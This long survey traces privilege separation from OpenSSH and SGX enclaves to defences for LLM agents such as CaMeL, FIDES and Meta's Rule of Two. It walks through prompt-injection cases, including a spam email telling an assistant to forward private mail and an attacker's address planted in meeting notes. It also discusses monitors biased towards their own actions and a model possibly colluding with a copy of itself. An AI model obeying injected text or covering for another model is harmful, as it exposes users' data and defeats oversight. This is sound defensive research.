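The Intel flaw shows why listing an interface's functions isn't enough. The dangerous setting was not an argument to any function, so a developer who read only the list of permitted calls would never have seen it.

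The runtime from Fortanix, a security company, is the closest thing to a test of a small interface. Its developers deliberately kept the interface narrow and wrote the runtime in Rust, a memory-safe language. Van Bulck and colleagues found two of their ten kinds of flaw in this runtime and seven in Graphene-SGX, which runs ordinary Linux programs and has to pass their many requests to the operating system. This suggests that the narrow interface helped, although the choice of language probably did too.

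One of the two flaws was in the check that protected the enclave. To decide whether a block of memory was safely outside, the runtime added the block's length to its starting address. A very large length could push the sum past the largest number the runtime could represent, making it wrap around to a small number, so that a block inside the enclave appeared to be outside. The developers fixed this by rejecting lengths that cause the sum to wrap around.

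Extra checks can also introduce flaws. Microsoft changed how its runtime handled text to prevent a subtle information leak, but the new code didn't mark where the text ended. A program could then read or write past the end, which was more dangerous than the leak.

Van Bulck and colleagues say correct checks would block every attack they describe, but they doubt developers will reliably write them. They prefer processors that treat pointers as capabilities, similar to the unforgeable tickets Hardy proposed. Untrusted code could not create a valid pointer into the enclave, so the runtime would not have to check for one. This would not protect a program that relies on a false process number, because that number is plain data rather than a pointer.

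### Why developers still divide programs by hand

Lefeuvre and colleagues surveyed 211 research works and 61 deployed systems. Fewer than 56 of the 1,520 widely installed Debian Linux packages they searched (under 4%) were divided into compartments. Most of the deployed designs came from academics or security professionals. In nearly all of them, developers chose the boundaries by hand and split the program into only two or three kinds of compartment.

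Automatic privilege separation tools have difficulty determining what a program's data means. A tool can trace which functions use a piece of data without identifying it as a password. Tools that analyse source code tend to give each part of the program more privileges than it needs, because they have to allow for everything the code might do. Tools that observe a running program grant only the privileges it uses during that run, so the program may fail when a user does something new.

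Researchers have also focused on different problems from the ones developers face. Many deployed programs give each client or website a separate process, but all the automated tools in the survey instead divide a program by its code, for example by isolating a library. Developers also want the rest of a program to keep working when one part crashes, which few research designs attempt. Speed matters too. An early version of Windows NT kept its graphics system in a separate compartment, but Microsoft soon abandoned this because it hurt performance.

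Most of the tools leave interface checks to the programmer. RLBox, which Firefox uses to isolate some of its libraries, is an exception. It uses the types of the data to add some checks automatically, and if it can't add one, the program won't compile until the programmer writes it. This stops a programmer from forgetting a check, but the check can still be wrong. Lefeuvre and colleagues predict that if compartments become common, interface flaws "will be the main vulnerabilities of tomorrow".

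### When flaws become cheap to find

Making attackers find a second flaw is a strong defence when each flaw takes an expert months to find, but a weaker one when software can find flaws quickly.

OpenSSH (2026) described this change in its August release notes for version 10.5. The developers had received many security reports, a large share of them from AI models or people using AI. Many turned out to have no security impact under realistic assumptions about an attacker, but the developers still welcomed them, especially with a human's analysis or a proposed fix. In several cases, another researcher independently found a bug that an AI tool had already identified. The developers concluded that attackers, who would not report such bugs, could probably find them too.

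They therefore decided to release fixes more often instead of saving them for the next planned version. OpenSSH's *release 10.4* (2026) had come out only five weeks earlier. Faster releases shorten the time between finding a flaw and fixing it, but they help only people who install the updates. Faster releases also suit small fixes better than the redesigns that many interface flaws need.

OpenSSH version 10.5 fixed a conflict between two reasonable safeguards in its agent, a program that stores a user's keys and uses them on request. The agent relies on a particular message to recognise connections from other machines, which it treats more strictly. When locked, it rejected many kinds of message, including that one, so remote connections could then perform operations meant only for local use. Another change, suggested by an engineer at Anthropic, makes the server check whether it accepts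 a type of key before reading the key, so people who have not logged in can reach less of the server's code.

Defenders can use the same tools to repair interfaces. *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair* (Hu, Sun and Olivier, 2026) combines the fuzzer ConfFuzz with a language model. When ConfFuzz finds a flaw, the system gives the model the relevant code, the details of the crash and an explanation of which side is untrusted. The model writes a repair, and the fuzzer tries the same attack and variations of it. If the repair fails or covers only some cases, the model tries again. After a set number of attempts, the system writes a report for a human developer. The final testing stage was unfinished at publication.

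Hu and colleagues tried the system on one flaw in Apache's Markdown module, whose interface has a single function and 71 flaws. Given a plain request, OpenAI's GPT-5 put the repair in the preferred place in two of ten attempts. In five, it put the check inside the untrusted module, which would stop the crash in an ordinary program, but an attacker who has hijacked the module can skip the check. With the extra information, the system chose the preferred place every time. The researchers defined that place themselves and told the model how to find it, so the perfect score partly reflects how well the model followed instructions. The test also covered only one flaw and two older models, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do.

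The repair was incomplete. It relied on a hypothetical function that can tell whether an address points to usable memory. Even with that function, the repair would accept an address that leads to a valid-looking table with the wrong contents. Hu and colleagues suggest adding stronger checks on the table's structure or asking a person to review unclear cases. They acknowledge that some false values can't be detected, because a value can have the right type and fall within the permitted range but still not be the one the program needed.

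## Which lessons still hold when the parts are language models?

Privilege separation still works when one of the parts is a language model, as long as the barrier and the checks are outside the model. Process isolation and withheld credentials limit the damage however the model behaves. Checking the model's output is harder because much of it is free text. If another model does the checking, it can give different verdicts on the same output, and it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

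### No barrier inside the prompt

An operating system keeps processes apart, but nothing comparable separates instructions from data inside a prompt, as David C points out.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that this rules out guaranteed protection against prompt injection. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers. The word "delete" gets the same numbers whether the user or a stranger wrote it. Suppose a test has to tell from such numbers whether a piece of text came from a trusted source, and both answers are equally likely. The lowest error rate that any test can achieve is

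P = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the numbers for trusted and untrusted text differ. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they follow the same distribution. At a TV of 0.9, even the best test for telling them apart would be wrong 5% of the time.

The argument is solid for the first step of the calculation, because trusted and untrusted text share common words. Later steps combine each token with its context and could separate the two kinds of text. Pant and colleagues assume that this separation is never complete, and cite successful attacks on real models in support. Their result therefore means that training cannot guarantee the separation, though some attacks may still fail. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion more directly, arguing that if a model learns to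 recognise instructions by their content, an attacker can write content that looks like an instruction.

Developers can still make attacks harder. David C reports that Microsoft had some success with marking outside text as data, but he warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword them endlessly. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) goes further, describing models trained on text divided into labelled blocks of instructions and data. The model should carry out an instruction only when an explicit call names its block. This training may make models more reliable, but they still learn the rule from examples, and nothing enforces it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise treats delimiters and role labels as useful practice but not as a hard security boundary.

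Pant and colleagues list three kinds of design that their result does not cover. A model could process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks, or its internal connections could block untrusted text from influencing decisions about actions. Both would require a different kind of model. The third lets software outside the model decide which actions may run, which developers can do with existing models.

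### Free text and changeable verdicts

OpenSSH's monitor process can check nearly everything in a request, such as whether the request is allowed at this stage and whether the password is correct. Code can also check some of an agent's messages. It can require a date to be a real date or a recipient to be in the user's address book, but it can't confirm that a summary is faithful or that an email draft says what the user meant. Values with the right type but the wrong content are routine for an agent, whereas in Apache's Markdown module such a value was the difficult case left over after a repair.

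The usual approach is to have a model read the text. A developer can make the model's outputs for identical text more consistent by reducing their randomness, but an attacker can keep changing the text.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as something they had just done than when the user supplied it in a new conversation. Ten models rated actions such as code changes and the handling of confidential email. In one setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a prompt injection. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the disclosure of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, and 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action.

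The bias came from the action's place in the conversation. Telling a model that it had written the action had little effect by itself, and more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. Starting a new conversation for each check avoids the problem, but a developer could easily miss the need to do this. The bias was strongest when models judged actions they had just generated, and developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples from elsewhere. The models in the study are more than a year old, so the size of the bias may differ in newer ones.

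### What carries over

| Technique | In OpenSSH | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | The operating system confines the child process | Works on the software that runs the agent and its tools |
| Withheld credentials | The child never receives the private key | Works if code outside the model holds the credential |
| Table of permitted requests | The child can make only listed requests, in a set order | Works for types of action, but the right order depends on the task |
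| Checks on the privileged side | The monitor process uses its own records | Works where code has a reliable record to check against |
| Validating content | Messages have fixed formats | Weak for free text |
| Repeatable checks | The same request in the same state gets the same answer | Lost if a model makes the check |

Agent software already uses the techniques in the first two rows. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, by the security company Sophos, describes OpenClaw, an agent program that can run each session's tools in a separate container. This is "not a perfect security boundary", according to OpenClaw's documentation. The containers are also optional, as privilege separation in OpenSSH was until 2017, so they protect only the people who turn them on. Another tool, nono, has the operating system restrict which files an agent can reach, and keeps credentials out of the agent's memory. The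 model cannot override these restrictions.

As with OpenSSH's private key, a hijacked agent can't steal a credential withheld from it but can still request actions that the credential permits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it may take there, so security teams must also verify on whose behalf the agent is acting. Tymshare's compiler lacked this information when it overwrote the billing records.

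David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model that reads email from strangers would have no access to privileged tools. The rule would prevent most confused-deputy attacks, but it would also forbid many of the assistants people want, such as one that reads incoming mail and updates the user's calendar.

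### Should the trusted part check requests or write the plan?

In OpenSSH, the trusted part checks and answers requests from the untrusted part, and an agent can work the same way. In Bhattarai and Vu's design, the untrusted model chooses an action from a fixed list and fills in its details. Ordinary code then allows or refuses the action based on the user's identity, the session and the labels on the data. If the code allows it, trusted software calls the tool.

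Bhattarai and Vu prove that nothing the model writes can make a refused action run. The proof assumes that the checking code is correct and that no action can bypass it. Ensuring both is the hard part, and it is left to the programmer. OpenSSH's username flaw was a mistake in this kind of code. Bhattarai and Vu also acknowledge that the checks do not prevent harm through permitted actions. If a user is allowed to send email, a hijacked agent can send a harmful message on their behalf.

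This limitation matters more for an agent than for a login server. A proper login follows one of a few sequences that the programmer knows in advance, so the monitor process can refuse everything else. An agent's proper sequence of actions depends on what the user wants. Sending a contract to a new address may be the purpose of one task and theft in another, and a fixed rule can't distinguish the two cases.

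The alternative is to have the trusted part write the plan before anything untrusted can influence it. Willison's design pairs a privileged model with a quarantined one. The privileged model is the trusted planner and sees only the user's request. The quarantined model reads the outside text and stores its results under labels. The planner can use a label in a later step without seeing the result stored under it, so a malicious email cannot make the planner add a step.

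The attacker can still change the values that go into the plan. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains this gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind found. For example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Someone who can put text in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, so the assistant follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker. DeepMind's design, CaMeL, addresses this by tracking where each value came from and applying rules before a tool uses it.

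A planner with a bad objective can also write harmful steps into the plan, so a protected plan still needs a gate. Even then, a wrong value can get through if the gate's rules accept it.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) openly borrows from Chromium's rule that code may have at most two of three dangerous properties. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should do no more than two of the following in one session:

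- process untrustworthy input;
- have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not work alone. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message telling it to forward the user's private mail. The developer can block this attack by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, running it without real private data, or having a person approve any draft to a new recipient before it is sent.

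One of the properties in Chromium's rule is an unsafe programming language, which developers can avoid by using Rust. Meta's list has no equivalent, because nobody knows how to build a model that is immune to prompt injection. Meta in effect assumes that every agent is vulnerable, and splits Chromium's "high privilege" into the power to read secrets and the power to act.

This division is suited to preventing data theft, because a thief needs the agent both to read the secret and to send it out. Willison had earlier called the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". But the rule is less convincing for other kinds of damage. An agent that reads strangers' text and can change things has only two of the three properties, yet it might delete or publish something without access to any private data. Reading messages only from trusted senders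 also leaves a gap, since a trusted sender may forward a stranger's message.

Meta accepts that the rule aims to prevent the most serious results of prompt injection, does not cover an agent's own mistakes, and is meant to supplement least privilege. Its example of an agent that reads outside text and can act, but has no access to private data, runs in a test environment where it can do little harm. These qualifications answer much of the objection, but they mean that a developer can't judge an agent safe by counting its properties.

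Human approval is another weak point. Meta warns that users may confirm an action without thinking. Willison has the same worry about CaMeL and mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message when tired from jet lag. Meta is looking into whether "oversight agents" could eventually do some of the approving. That would help only if the overseeing model detects the working agent's mistakes.

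### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers once had a similar hope for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. If each program fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, two given programs will fail together only once in a million cases.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to analyse radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random cases and compared its results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

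Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, we would expect only about 126 such cases, given each program's failure rate. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

All the common faults the researchers had analysed by then involved programs from both universities, so sharing a university did not explain the result. Some programmers made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points lie on a line, they tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had helped to debug.

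Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one problem and fairly short programs. They said it showed only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that voting was useless. Supporters of N-version programming still objected, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

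Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used three programming languages and 23 models from several companies, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. One very unreliable program accounts for most of the expected 115, which makes the gap look smaller than in 1986. Many programs from different agents failed on exactly the same cases. A common mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

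Majority voting still reduced failures. Across every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and the worst result fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting removes mistakes that only one program makes, but it returns the wrong answer when two of the three share a mistake.

### Language models share mistakes

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and measured how much voting improved reliability. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was 24%. Changing the prompt or the programming language helped much less than changing the model. The programs also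 failed together more often on extreme inputs, where voting would be most useful.

Language models' errors are also correlated outside programming. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the vote often failed to pick it.

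Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because one wrong option may tempt anybody. Whatever the cause, a second model that makes the same error won't catch it. Better models may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Both studies looked at models that are now old, so they can't show whether the trend has continued.

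### When a model checks a close relative

Shared mistakes affect how models judge answers as well as how they produce them. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested models as checkers on nine sets of problems and measured how much more accurate a model's answers became after a checker filtered out those it considered wrong. The gain was largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. Self-checking may have added so little partly because newer models already check their work while solving a problem.

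This weakness persists in a new conversation. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to medical-image questions. Each model worked in a fresh context and wasn't told which model had written the answers, but was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models'. The bias that Khullar and colleagues found depends on how the developer presents the action, but this one seems to come from the mistakes the model tends to make.

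A monitor that shares its agent's blind spots can let through many more harmful actions. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action by mistake in one of every 1,000 tasks, and its monitor misses 5% of harmful actions in a general test. If the two fail independently, one harmful action gets through in every 20,000 tasks. If the monitor instead misses half of the agent's mistakes because they share blind spots, one gets through in every 2,000. A developer therefore has to test the monitor on mistakes made by the agent it will supervise.

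These studies measured ordinary mistakes. An attacker can look for inputs that fool both models, and Pant and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same meaningless strings weakened several models' refusals. A model that misbehaves on purpose might also be lenient towards a copy of itself. Error rates on exam questions are weak evidence of how often either would happen.

Using a second copy of the same model to check the first can still be worthwhile if the second copy has something new to work with. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), the checker can concentrate on one claim, compare several attempts at the same task, and test the claim by looking up a source or redoing a calculation. It can also follow checks written by people, which may cover a requirement that every attempt missed.

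## How can a planner act without reading untrusted text?

A planner can work with an email it has never read if its plan refers to the email by name and ordinary code fills in the contents. Several designs since 2023 build on this idea. They differ mainly in what the planner may see and in how they check the values that go into the plan.

### Passing values by name

The design that Willison proposed in 2023, known as the Dual LLM pattern, has a third part besides the privileged model that plans and the quarantined model that reads. This part, the controller, is ordinary software. It talks to the user, runs both models, calls the tools and stores the results. Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email:

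1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email under the name VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it as VAR1 without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
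5. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the user sees the summary.

An attacker can still use the email to falsify the summary and mislead the person who reads it. Willison gives the example of a summary that persuades the user to paste a scrambled copy of their private data into a stranger's website. Images are also a risk, because displaying one means requesting it from a web address, and an attacker can have private data written into that address. The controller therefore has to restrict the links and images it displays.

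In Willison's design, the privileged model never sees the quarantined model's output, except for answers that code can check against a fixed list of categories. He called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that lets raw text through to the privileged model would also undo the protection.

### How CaMeL handles an address from the meeting notes

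In the example of the document for Bob, an attacker who can add text to the meeting notes can change the address without altering the plan. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this gap and set out to close it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

Their design, CaMeL, keeps the two models but tracks every value. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. For Bob's document, the program would look roughly like this:

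```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

A purpose-built interpreter runs the program and attaches an information-flow label to each value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this label as a record of the value's sources and permitted readers. DeepMind calls these labels capabilities. Unlike Hardy's capabilities, which let their holder use a file, they describe a piece of data. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions, so the address, which came from the notes, counts as untrusted.

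Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. The policy is a short function that takes the proposed call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

| Component | What it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged model (the trusted planner) | The user's request and descriptions of the tools | Write the program |
| Quarantined model | The notes and one question about them | Return an answer |
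| Interpreter | The program, every value and every label | Call tools |
| Policy for sending email | The address, the document and their labels | Allow or refuse the call |

In Willison's account, the policy allows an email to go out without the user's approval only if the recipient is trusted. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve the message. A policy can also check whether the recipient is on the document's list of permitted readers. Either check would catch an attacker who put their own address in the notes.

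The labels limit where data can go, but neither check verifies that the address is Bob's. The true address and a false one both come from the notes and get the same label, so an honest request triggers the same question to the user as a malicious one, unless Bob is already a known contact. An attacker could also name somebody else who is allowed to read the document. The document's title comes from the notes too, so Bob might receive the wrong file.

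The split also has a privacy benefit. Finding an address in a page of notes is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that runs the larger planning model then never sees the notes.

### Labels that follow the conversation

CaMeL's planner commits to a program before any tool runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the planner choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, as an ordinary agent does. FIDES gives every piece of data a label that records whether the data is trusted and who may read it.

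Combining data makes the label stricter. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both. Likewise, a text is trusted only if everything it draws on is trusted.

The planner's conversation has a label too. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the conversation's, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For an email, the planner might see the date but only names for the subject and body. It has three options:

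- It can pass the variable to another tool.
- It can have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents, with the answer going into a new variable.
- It can open the variable and read the text.

In FIDES, once the planner opens an untrusted variable to read its text, the whole conversation becomes untrusted from then on, and the policy blocks any consequential action the planner proposes. The policy may still allow such actions if the planner has opened only a very restricted answer, such as yes or no.

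Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows a consequential tool call only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. The second allows information to go only to people who may read it. A designer can loosen the first policy for particular arguments, for example by requiring the choice of a chat message's recipient to be trusted but not its text. Bob's address would still fail, because it came from the notes.

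### What else should the planner not see?

An earlier design, f-secure, lets the planner see only trusted tool results. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, give the example of a user who wants the manager notified if any budget exceeds $1,000. A search finds three emails about budgets, one of them from an attacker. Ordinary code, which they call a security monitor, checks each email separately. It shows the planner the two from colleagues and withholds the attacker's, so the planner can use the budget figures in the colleagues' emails to decide what to do next.

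The check applies only to what the planner reads. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) points out that f-secure does not check whether the arguments of every tool call are trusted. f-secure would protect the steps for sending Bob's document, but an attacker could still supply the address.

In CaMeL, FIDES and f-secure, the planner has to read the tools' descriptions to know what it can do. This is risky if outside developers supply the tools. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues tested an existing system, IsolateGPT, with two taxi fare apps. One app's description contained an instruction to leave out the other app, and the planner followed it.

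ACE prevents this by planning in two stages. In the first, a model sees only the user's request, invents the tools it would need, such as "file reader" and "email sender", and writes a program that uses them. In the second, a model matches each imaginary tool with an installed app. It judges every pair separately so that one app's description can't affect how another app is judged. Code then checks where the program would send data, and each app runs in its own container.

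*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) catalogues several of these ideas. The designs share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The catalogue includes the Dual LLM pattern, CaMeL's approach of writing a program, and some simpler designs. In one, the model only picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. In another, a separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, so a malicious document can't affect how the others are read. Bernstein recommended the same separation for a mail reader that handles many messages.

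### What the guarantees cover

Wu and colleagues prove that untrusted text cannot influence f-secure's choice of steps. Take two collections of information, Q₁ and Q₂, that contain the same trusted items but any untrusted items at all. For every request q and every sequence of steps π,

Pr(π | q, Q₁) = Pr(π | q, Q₂)

An attacker who rewrites the untrusted items therefore does not change the probability of any sequence. The proof assumes that the labels are right, that nobody has compromised the tools, and that the model behaves well when it reads only trusted text. It does not cover attacks that only stop the system from working. Costa and colleagues object that the implementation of f-secure still lets untrusted data affect plans indirectly. One possible route is that untrusted data determines whether a step fails, since the planner has to write a new step whenever one does.

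Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy. Suppose two data stores hold the same public data but different secrets. If the agent carries out the same steps on both, the public data must still be identical afterwards, so the agent can't copy a secret into a public place.

Explicit secrecy does not cover what an agent's choice of steps reveals. An agent that books a meeting only when a secret figure is high reveals something about the figure without copying it. A stronger property, noninterference, would prevent this, but Costa and colleagues rejected it because it would forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. Their threat model also excludes clues from timing and the size of network messages, and it treats the user's messages, the AI model and the tool descriptions as trusted.

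CaMeL has no comparable theorem. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states that CaMeL's structure keeps the agent's tool calls within a program that the planner wrote from trusted information, and that untrusted data can decide which branch of the program runs but cannot add a new one. For example, if the program pays an invoice when an email describes it as urgent, the email's sender can trigger the payment unless a policy blocks it.

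Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two places where CaMeL's tracking can leak secrets. The interpreter updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable, but a variable that stays the same can also reveal which branch the program took. The second leak is in a loop outside the interpreter, which restarts the program after a failure and does not track labels. Whether a policy blocked a run may depend on a secret, so repeated runs can reveal the secret piece by piece. An outsider can't write CaMeL's program, so either leak seems to require the planner to write a leaking program, by accident or on purpose.

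Their alternative is a small programming language in which every operation passes labels on. They prove noninterference for all programs in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, and a computer has checked the proof. The proof allows for what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. A programmer can still override a label, but only with an explicit command that a reviewer can find in the code.

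ACE uses a static check, in which code analyses the whole program before it runs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the check is sound, because Python is too complicated to analyse fully.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a 2024 benchmark for agents that face prompt injection. Some of its creators later built CaMeL. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. To test security, researchers pair these tasks with attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. They report how many tasks the agent completes and how often the attacker succeeds.

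Costa and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare FIDES with a basic agent. These are the percentages of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent. With policies, none succeeded against either agent, by the researchers' own count. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted a few successes, including some where a policy had blocked the tool. The policies therefore provided the security, and the variables in FIDES recovered some of the lost usefulness.

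Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the basic agent under the same policies. Costa and colleagues emphasise this improvement, but a company that now runs an unprotected agent would compare the 50% with the 84% completed without protection. That gap narrows with a better model. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES led the basic agent under policies by 16 percentage points and completed 68% of tasks in the travel setting.

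The researchers found zero successful attacks partly because they labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. That gives a clear baseline, but a company labelling its own data would not know in advance where attacks will appear.

For CaMeL, the results vary widely. In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that it completed 77% of the tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent. The first version had given 67%, the figure that Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite. Later tests by other researchers were less favourable:

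- Hu and colleagues, the designers of Twin Agent, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. CaMeL completed 30.9% of tasks and stopped every attack. The default agent completed 61.9%, and 41.5% of attacks on it succeeded. The test allowed CaMeL's planner three attempts at a program instead of ten. With ten, the original paper had reported about 35% for this model.
- *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of an adapted version of CaMeL's published code. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the rival design that the paper introduces, completed 59 and let a few attacks through.
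- Garby and colleagues tested only the banking tasks. Turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed. An agent written in their own language did about as well as CaMeL without the checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

The planning model explains part of the spread, because the planner has to write a working program without seeing any of the data. Weaker models often fail at this. Developers of rival systems ran all three tests and had to adapt or limit CaMeL in two of them, so its low scores may understate what a well-tuned version can do. Its security result held up in both tests that covered the whole benchmark.

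Li and colleagues also tested ACE on other benchmarks. On InjecAgent, it stopped the attack in all 1,054 cases with every model they tried. It used the right app in 84% of cases with GPT-4o but in only about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen 2.5. InjecAgent does not check whether the final answer is correct. On a second benchmark, ACE ran an attacker's app three times in 2,000 trials. Each time, the app's description suited the user's task, and the hidden instructions played no part.

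### Tasks that no one can plan in advance

Some requests can't become a fixed plan, because the right steps depend on what the agent finds. Costa and colleagues give the example of checking three emails for a meeting request and creating a calendar event if there is one. They sorted AgentDojo's tasks and found this dependence in 5% of the workspace tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks.

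Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Once FIDES has read the file, it treats the conversation as untrusted, and its policy blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended. A user who wanted a bill paid would probably disagree, but an attack could also use a file containing payment instructions, and the file's label doesn't show whether the user meant to rely on it.

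CaMeL can include a branch for each possibility its planner predicts, but it can't handle a file whose instructions could be anything. FIDES can adapt as it runs, as long as a restricted answer is enough for its next decision. Deciding how much that answer can safely contain is a separate problem.

### Who writes the policies, and who approves the exceptions?

CaMeL needs somebody to write a policy for every tool and label all the data. DeepMind's researchers list this among its main limitations and say that prompt injection is not solved. Tallam and Miller expect an organisation with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicate and inconsistent rules. They recommend a central set of rules written in a language made for the purpose.

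Labels can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, but someone may have shared it more widely since. The policy will then block some harmless messages. A label that is too permissive, such as one that marks a public web page as trusted, would let an attacker's text reach the planner.

When a policy doesn't settle a case, the system prompts the user, and users who see too many prompts stop reading them. Tallam and Miller suggest reducing the number of prompts with three tiers. The agent could read public data freely, ask for a quick confirmation before changing something in the user's own files, and need strong approval before doing anything irreversible. The idea is sensible, but they did not test it in CaMeL. It would change little in Bob's case, because sending an email is irreversible and so belongs in the strictest tier.

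A policy may also stop a task after most of the work is done. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security team's agent that investigates an alert and then cuts a computer off from the network, a step that requires approval. If the plan had no approval step, CaMeL would detect this only when it reached the end. CaMeLoT, their addition to CaMeL, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It maps all the states the program could reach and searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planner receives a description of the path and can repair the program.

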